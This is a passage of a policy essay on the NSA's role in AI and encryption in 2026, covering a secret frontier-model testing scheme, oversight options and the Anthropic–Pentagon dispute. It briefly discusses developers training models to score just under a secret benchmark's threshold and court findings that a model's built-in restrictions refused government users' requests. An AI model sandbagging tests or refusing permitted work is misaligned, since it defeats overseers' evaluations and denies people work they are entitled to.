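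The accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that national security systems already could not use any of the methods to be removed, and that the NSA did not describe them as broken. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the faster move that day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto). British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

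On 5 December the companies added that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography Anthropic published on 30 November. Both companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

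Two companies found weaknesses in the mathematics of deployed encryption within what they call "recent months", after decades in which outside cryptographers had published nothing comparable. This suggests that AI has made secrets shorter-lived, but the companies didn't say they had found the same weaknesses, and a single episode can't establish a yearly rate.

No one has yet confirmed which algorithms the discoveries affect, but Soghoian collected the clues. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected. The NSA's list of methods to remove led Valsorda to infer that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of the curves built from the NSA's seeds, was "broken". Cryptographers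 call a method broken when an attack on it is easier than expected, even if the attack would still take far too long to carry out. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

Even if P-256 is weak, the October discovery about its seeds is still reassuring, because the companies describe a weakness in the mathematics, not one that somebody planted. But the NSA could have known about it. Soghoian thinks whether it did is the central question of the episode, since an earlier warning would have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration. The agency approved P-256 for information up to Secret until 2015, when it began to require a larger curve. It presented the change as part of its preparations for quantum computers. Wanting a bigger safety margin would explain the change as well as secret knowledge would, and only people with access to classified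 records can tell which explanation is right.

### The reported request to stop

VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause research into cracking encryption. By his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. He also reported that the NSA had sometimes held up unreleased models.

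A Reuters article the next day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added details from two anonymous sources. They said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one source dated Anthropic's pause to October. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposed rules on clearances and first looks would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

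By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they are strengthening the safeguards that stop models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They have not publicly confirmed a pause in research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how people conduct such sensitive work and "who sees what when".

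The defensive argument for a pause is that organisations will need years to replace their encryption, and a foreign service that stole the method could read their messages in the meantime. But Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign AI companies would carry on. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warned that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. One of the sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead.

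A pause would suit the NSA's codebreakers as well as its defenders, so the request alone is weak evidence of which duty came first. Who gets to see the paused work would be better evidence. The pause looks like defence if the findings quickly reach the people at NIST who maintain civilian standards, but if only the NSA gets them, its codebreakers gain a private advantage. Soghoian notes that NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures, so it doesn't settle who will see the work.

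The public warning is some evidence that the NSA puts defence first, especially as VandeHei reported that it came sooner than even the companies had anticipated. But this was an easy case, because at least two companies already knew about the weaknesses and the agency couldn't have kept them to itself for long. A codebreaker also loses less by disclosing a weakness in encryption than an ordinary software flaw, because replacing the old methods takes years and new encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a signals intelligence agency has every reason to do the same. Revealing a valuable weakness that nobody else knew about would be much stronger evidence that defence comes first.

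### Splitting the two missions

One remedy is to move the defenders to a separate agency. A review group that President Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended this for the NSA in December 2013. Obama didn't adopt it, and in 2016 the agency brought its attackers and defenders closer together, then created a cybersecurity directorate in 2019. Supporters of a split think that a defender whose boss also runs the spies will be overruled too often, and that companies will hesitate to report flaws to an agency that might use them. Opponents reply that the best defenders learn from breaking into systems, and that a separate agency would hear later, or not at all, what foreign hackers are doing.

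Britain kept the missions together but gave the defenders unusual influence. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, published its own equities process in 2018. Its stated default is to disclose flaws, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the decisions. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about a Windows flaw, later known as BlueKeep, that could have let malware spread from computer to computer as WannaCry did. Part of an intelligence agency thus gave up the basis for a tool comparable to EternalBlue, though outsiders can't tell whether GCHQ had used the flaw first.

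Germany separated cyber defence from spying. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office, began work in 1991 and now belongs to the interior ministry. The separation is incomplete, because the same ministry is responsible for the federal police and domestic intelligence, both of which want to hack suspects' devices. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that BSI had helped to develop the police's surveillance software. A separate defence agency also does not stop spies from keeping software flaws secret. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to make all state bodies report the flaws they knew of to BSI, but lost power without passing such a law.

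Neither country appears to publish how many flaws it keeps, so their results can't be compared directly. The British case suggests that who has the power to decide matters more than how the agencies are organised. For ordinary software flaws, the United States could probably get much of the benefit of a split by taking the secretariat away from the NSA, appointing a defender as chair, and banning operational use of anything a company reports for repair.

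That ban would be hard to enforce for the kind of discovery AI companies made in 2026. An auditor can check whether an agency has built a stolen-password tool or used a particular Windows flaw, but a codebreaker who has read a new mathematical method can't forget it. This is a good reason to send such findings to a civilian body first. NIST is the obvious candidate, but it accepted Dual_EC partly because it relied on the NSA's expertise, and outside reviewers advised it in 2014 to hire more cryptographers. Without enough cryptographers, it would have to ask the NSA what the findings meant.

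## Secret testing and public accountability

If NIST has to ask the NSA what a discovery means, the public is even less able to check the answer. The argument's fifth premise is that people outside the agencies can check their work, and the American scheme for testing frontier models is the hardest case for that premise. Under the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, an intelligence agency applies a secret test to products that millions of people use.

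### The scheme on paper

The order was a compromise. According to the Miami Herald, Trump put off a signing planned for 21 May because he feared the text would endanger America's lead over China, and his administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea. In section 3 of the version he signed, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

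1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack, and choose a threshold.
2. The NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
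4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The wording is also somewhat unclear about what the NSA director decides. Trump told the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gave "such a determination" to the director. Taken literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but most commentators think it means the director decides on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, which would let one official set the threshold and apply it.

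The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could score low and still expose its users' private data or help someone make a biological weapon. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order for leaving out privacy, civil liberties and public safety.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. That statement doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, and the government used one of those powers the same month.

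### What is known of its operation

Officials have confirmed very little. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the framework was complete by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House chose not to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unreleased. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model.

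Most of the other details come from unnamed people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either term. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limit to apply to the company's own staff. If so, the scheme would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many other proposals don't cover.

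The framework leaves out open-weight models, though *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that officials were considering adding them. The exclusion covers American open-weight models, for which a test before release matters most because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also covers Chinese models, and one defence of it is that their developers would not volunteer anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models. The best closed models are still ahead of the open ones, so the exclusion may do limited harm for now.

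The government does not appear to have published the scheme's cost. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a chip shortage was hampering the spy agencies' work with new models. The administration wanted $9 billion from Congress, partly for data centres that could run Nvidia's advanced chips, and was moving $800 million from other uses to get computing power sooner. That money would pay for using AI as well as testing it, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the tests.

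In June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the shutdown at 19 days. She adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then had a two-week restricted rollout, and that roughly 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria.

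On 6 December VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He named no models and gave no source for the claim, and he may have been counting the two Anthropic models from June. It is also unclear how officials could have "rejected" a model, since the scheme is voluntary and there is no licence to refuse. The developers may have agreed to hold back, or officials may have used or threatened to use some other power. Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down, but its denial was too general to confirm or refute the report.

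### Reasons to use a spy agency

VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, and some of the best tools there are highly classified.

The NSA also knows what foreign hackers can already do. A civilian tester can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated company, but the agency can assess whether the model would give Chinese or Russian intelligence an ability they lack. It could also test a model against real weaknesses in military networks, which nobody could safely include in a public benchmark.

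Secrecy also helps keep a test useful, because developers can't train their models on the answers. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold to avoid scrutiny. Hickok, who opposes the scheme, accepts that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can't detect.

These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but not everything else. Students can know an exam's syllabus and pass mark without seeing its questions. De Mooy cites export control as a precedent, where the government published limits such as the length of encryption keys but kept its assessment methods classified. A published limit does encourage companies to stop just short of it. She acknowledges this problem with limits on computing power, which developers can get round by improving a model after its main training. But a description of the abilities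 that trigger a review would be harder to evade and would reveal little to a foreign spy.

### What secrecy costs

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered. The public had no chance to comment on the criteria. The firm also thinks foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

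Mistakes are harder to find in a secret test. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed that a setup error had helped OpenAI's models in its hardest hacking test, so readers could discount the result. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark might hold back a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and outsiders wouldn't know to discount the result.

The NSA is also a customer of the companies whose models it judges, and its trials of Mythos against foreign networks show that it values those models. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a former senior official who said that cutting off the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". Parts of the NSA did briefly lose access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute, according to DiMolfetta. The agency has a reason to be lenient, because it wants its supplier's models to stay available, but also a reason to be strict, because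 few others have the same hacking tool while a review continues. The order makes the government's early access subject to rules on "use", which could forbid spying with a model under review, but those rules are presumably in the unpublished framework.

Outsiders can't easily tell caution from favouritism. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't relax limits on some military uses of its models. If officials secretly blocked an Anthropic model, they might have found a real danger or be punishing a company they dislike. Even honest officials would have trouble proving why they had blocked it.

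Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces". Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers join, customers and courts may start to treat the review as a normal precaution, and a company that stays out will look reckless. Since the 19-day shutdown, developers also know what officials can do to a company that doesn't cooperate.

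### Oversight by people with clearances

The public may not need to see the test if people it trusts can see it. The NSA's decisions could be reviewed by inspectors general, who investigate agencies from inside the government, by the congressional intelligence committees, or by outside experts with security clearances. The best evidence on how well this works comes from surveillance, where the NSA has had overseers of this kind since the 1970s.

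From 2006 a secret court let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Analysts were allowed to search the records only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In early 2009 the court learned that the agency had been checking new records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or about 11 per cent, had met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The court had been approving the programme for more than two years, relying on the NSA's inaccurate descriptions of its system.

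The intelligence committees knew about the programme, but their members could not tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". Snowden's leaks that June showed that it did. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent body whose members have clearances, reported that the programme had no viable legal basis. The Board had also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

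The secret overseers caught breaches of the rules, though late. But they kept renewing a programme that lasted only two more years once the public could debate it. That suggests they are better at checking whether an agency follows its rules than at judging whether the rules are good. With AI, they might discover that the NSA had scored a model wrongly but never ask whether the threshold was sensible.

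Inspectors general have done well when they had access to the files and could publish what they found. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Of 29 other applications he then selected, four were missing their supporting files, and the other 25 all had apparent errors.

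Reviewers of AI tests could check a result by repeating the test, which reviewers of surveillance cannot do. If a second team got a very different result from the same model, at least one of the tests would be flawed. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, to act as assessors, with the final decision left to the agencies. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. But they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking, because they depend heavily on defence money. Another candidate, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, has long worked for the NSA.

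Overseers also need protection from the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, and removed three members of the privacy board, leaving it without a quorum. His June order doesn't make up for the lost oversight. Hickok notes that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Publishing those figures would reveal almost nothing about the tests themselves. She also wants the reviewers to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report.

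### Civilian testers

The British institute shows that a government can test AI's hacking ability and publish the results while keeping dangerous details private. It even disclosed its own accident of July 2026. The institute relies on developers' cooperation, as the NSA does, but outsiders can judge and criticise its methods.

CAISI, its American counterpart, had a similar job. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it the task of leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that testing under these agreements would take place in classified environments, so even the civilian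 body was moving towards secrecy.

The White House has also weakened CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the new order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked officials to let the centre publish again as far as possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but pointed out that CAISI's published tests had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. A secret test could have found the same flaws without helping those businesses.

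This history weakens the argument that only the NSA has the people for the job. That may be true in Washington today, but Britain built a capable civilian tester by giving it far more money than CAISI gets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a national laboratory for the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. A civilian laboratory would still need the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, but the NSA could supply that as an adviser without deciding the result.

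### Bills before Congress

Representative Lori Trahan argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. Her FRONTIER Act is one of three major proposals that the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

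Moving the regulator to the Commerce Department would not make it transparent. CAISI is already there, and the White House could silence it because no law required it to publish. A bill would have to require the regulator to publish and make its head hard to dismiss.

Senator Mark Warner would keep the NSA as a tester but make the scheme more public and compulsory. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would have a board inside NIST work out which abilities pose a serious risk. The NSA, NIST, CISA, the Commerce Secretary and the Treasury would each choose some of the board's members. The Commerce Secretary would also add outside experts and sponsor them for Top Secret clearances. Someone other than the NSA would therefore define the risk and see the secret evidence. Developers would have to give the NSA's AI security unit access to a frontier model, including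 its weights, at least 21 days before release, and NIST would keep a register of the models.

Warner's bill compels access but doesn't give the NSA a veto. The agency would offer security advice, which the developer could ignore. A developer that refused access would have a week to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The largest AI companies could easily afford the minimum fine, which comes to $36.5 million a year. The bill doesn't exempt open-weight models, so it would close the gap in the present scheme. It would also give one agency copies of many companies' weights, making it a very attractive target for foreign spies.

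### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has moved AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI, and to protect the interests of all Americans. A week earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord that, according to the AP, would effectively let the industry police itself.

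The task force is not known to run tests or to have legal powers of its own, but it matters for accountability because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice, though this was not an announced reason. Clayton could use the position to make the NSA explain its decisions to other departments. But his job also includes keeping America ahead, so he is not an independent check on the tests. Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. That may give them a hearing, but they can't check the tests because they aren't allowed to see the results.

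### What an outsider can conclude

Suppose an outsider thinks one new model in five is too dangerous to release. Suppose also that a good test would stop 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly stop 10 per cent of the safe ones, while a useless test would let everything through. When the outsider hears that a model has passed, how reassuring this is depends on how likely they think the test is to be good.

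| Outsider's confidence that the test is good | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 7.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 12.6 per cent |
| 0 per cent | 20 per cent |

An NSA official who has good reason to trust the test can be fairly relaxed about the model. An outsider who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the test is good should still put the chance that the model is dangerous at about one in eight. If the outsider also thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the developer submitted the model at all, the figure rises to 16.6 per cent, close to the outsider's estimate before the test. Publishing which models the NSA has reviewed, or having independent assessors repeat some of the tests, would make the same result much more informative without revealing any test questions.

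The real scheme is less informative than the illustration because it has no official pass. The NSA director decides whether a model is good at hacking, but a developer may still release a covered model. A release therefore doesn't mean that officials found the model safe, and people can't learn from it whether the model is honest or dependable.

Acting on a secret warning is easier to justify than acting on a secret reassurance. In December, organisations had good reason to speed up their move to new encryption without seeing the weakness. Several companies with different interests supported the warning, and a false alarm would mostly have meant spending money on work they had to do anyway. A hospital that relies on an AI agent because the NSA has privately approved it could harm patients if the agency is wrong, and the hospital would have no way to find the mistake beforehand.

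## Military use and benefit to the public

Aguirre's argument also needs the premise that the public shares the benefit. A hospital could have excellent reasons to believe the NSA's tests but gain nothing if the agencies kept the AI they had secured for soldiers and spies. The premise also fails if the government turns secured AI against the people it is supposed to protect, or if only well-connected organisations can use it. It could fail, too, if an American programme frightens other countries into building more weapons, which might leave everyone less safe, including Americans.

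### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use is well documented, and many of the facts are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

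In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened otherwise to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

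Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Early in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws meant to protect government systems from dangerous suppliers. One of them, passed in 2010, defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries.

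The government did not consistently behave as if it feared sabotage. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of Michael's department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The NSA was reportedly still using it in August.

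### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the designations rested on different statutes. The company challenged them in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law and the wider bans, though the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first.

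Michael had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model stays the same until it is replaced, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

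On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block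 US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings conflict less on the technical facts than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic can't access a model once it is installed, but Katsas could still be right to worry about what the model might do on its own because of its training. However, a model from any company might refuse an order. In FitzGerald and colleagues' test of military questions, GPT 5.2 refused about twice as often as Claude 4.5 Opus. The one incident of refusals that Lin describes involved a health agency using the commercial version of Claude. The risk of unexpected refusals is therefore a good reason to test every model before relying on it, but it does little to justify singling out Anthropic.

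For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling blocks the broader bans. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

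### Elected authority and private limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company whose limits seem wise today might later refuse to help defend an ally that its executives dislike. Katsas wrote that it is for the president and the Secretary of War to "determine how best to balance the competing risks". Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This is the most worrying example, because no commander could accept having to make such a call during a missile attack.

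This argument is strong against a supplier that can interfere after the sale, but weaker against one that states its limits beforehand, because the government can read the contract and go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Refusing to sell is also different from vetoing a military decision, and the risk designation went well beyond choosing another supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

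The White House settled part of the dispute in its own favour in NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security. No company may disable, degrade or materially change an AI system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Agencies must also bring in several competing vendors quickly, so that they do not depend on any single company.

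The rule against interference is ordinary good security, and a hospital would want the same clause in its own contract. But if a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it has already delivered, it can't withdraw the model until the government agrees. The rule also doesn't affect refusals that come from a model's training, since those were there before delivery.

The termination rule has more effect on what the government can do with AI. Companies that insist on limits lose their contracts, leaving only those that accept the government's terms. After a few years, the agencies might have many competing suppliers, none of which would object to any lawful use. Whether this should concern the public depends on how much the law forbids.

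### What the law leaves open

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If his statement is accurate, Anthropic was asking for limits that the Pentagon already accepted. The department could reply that it objected only to a company writing them.

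But American law is less clear than Parnell suggested. Agencies can buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. The labour required used to limit this kind of surveillance. If an analyst needs ten minutes to read one person's records, profiling ten million people would take more than 800 analysts a full year. At ten cents a person, a model could do it for $1 million. Each purchase and search might be lawful, yet most people would call the result mass surveillance.

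EPIC thinks NSPM-11 makes this problem worse. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that came with a framework banning certain uses of AI, identifying others as needing extra scrutiny, and setting minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum has no such framework. EPIC also objects that it refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover many non-citizens in the country.

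The memorandum's defenders see more continuity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents it as a way to get the best AI to soldiers and intelligence staff while "ensuring their responsible use". Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, approves of the rule that commanders answer for how they use AI (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He writes that experts from both parties have long wanted this and that Biden's policy was consistent with it. But he questions whether this White House will follow its own rules, since a commander's accountability means little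 if the people above him don't respect Congress or the courts.

In the same publication, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that everyone agrees there should be limits, but nobody has settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set them. He would leave it to Congress, which seems the best answer to both sides' arguments because elected representatives would decide and no supplier would have to. It would also fill a gap in Katsas's formula, which mentions the president and the Secretary of War but not the legislature. A limit in a contract is a poor substitute for a law, since the next vendor may not ask for it. But until Congress acts, the only other limit on some of these uses may be the executive's own reading of what is lawful.

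### Autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

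The 2023 directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so a commander who launches a drone into an area and lets it choose among the tanks there might be exercising enough judgement. The directive is also a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic was asking for a firmer limit than the government had set itself.

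NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to revise the directive, and it is unclear whether it has finished. Horowitz thinks an update is sensible because the technology has changed so much, and that a clearer text would help because the public now reads a document written for officials. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the whole memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", which is some reason to expect looser reviews. But the new text might keep the requirement for human judgement and mainly shorten the paperwork.

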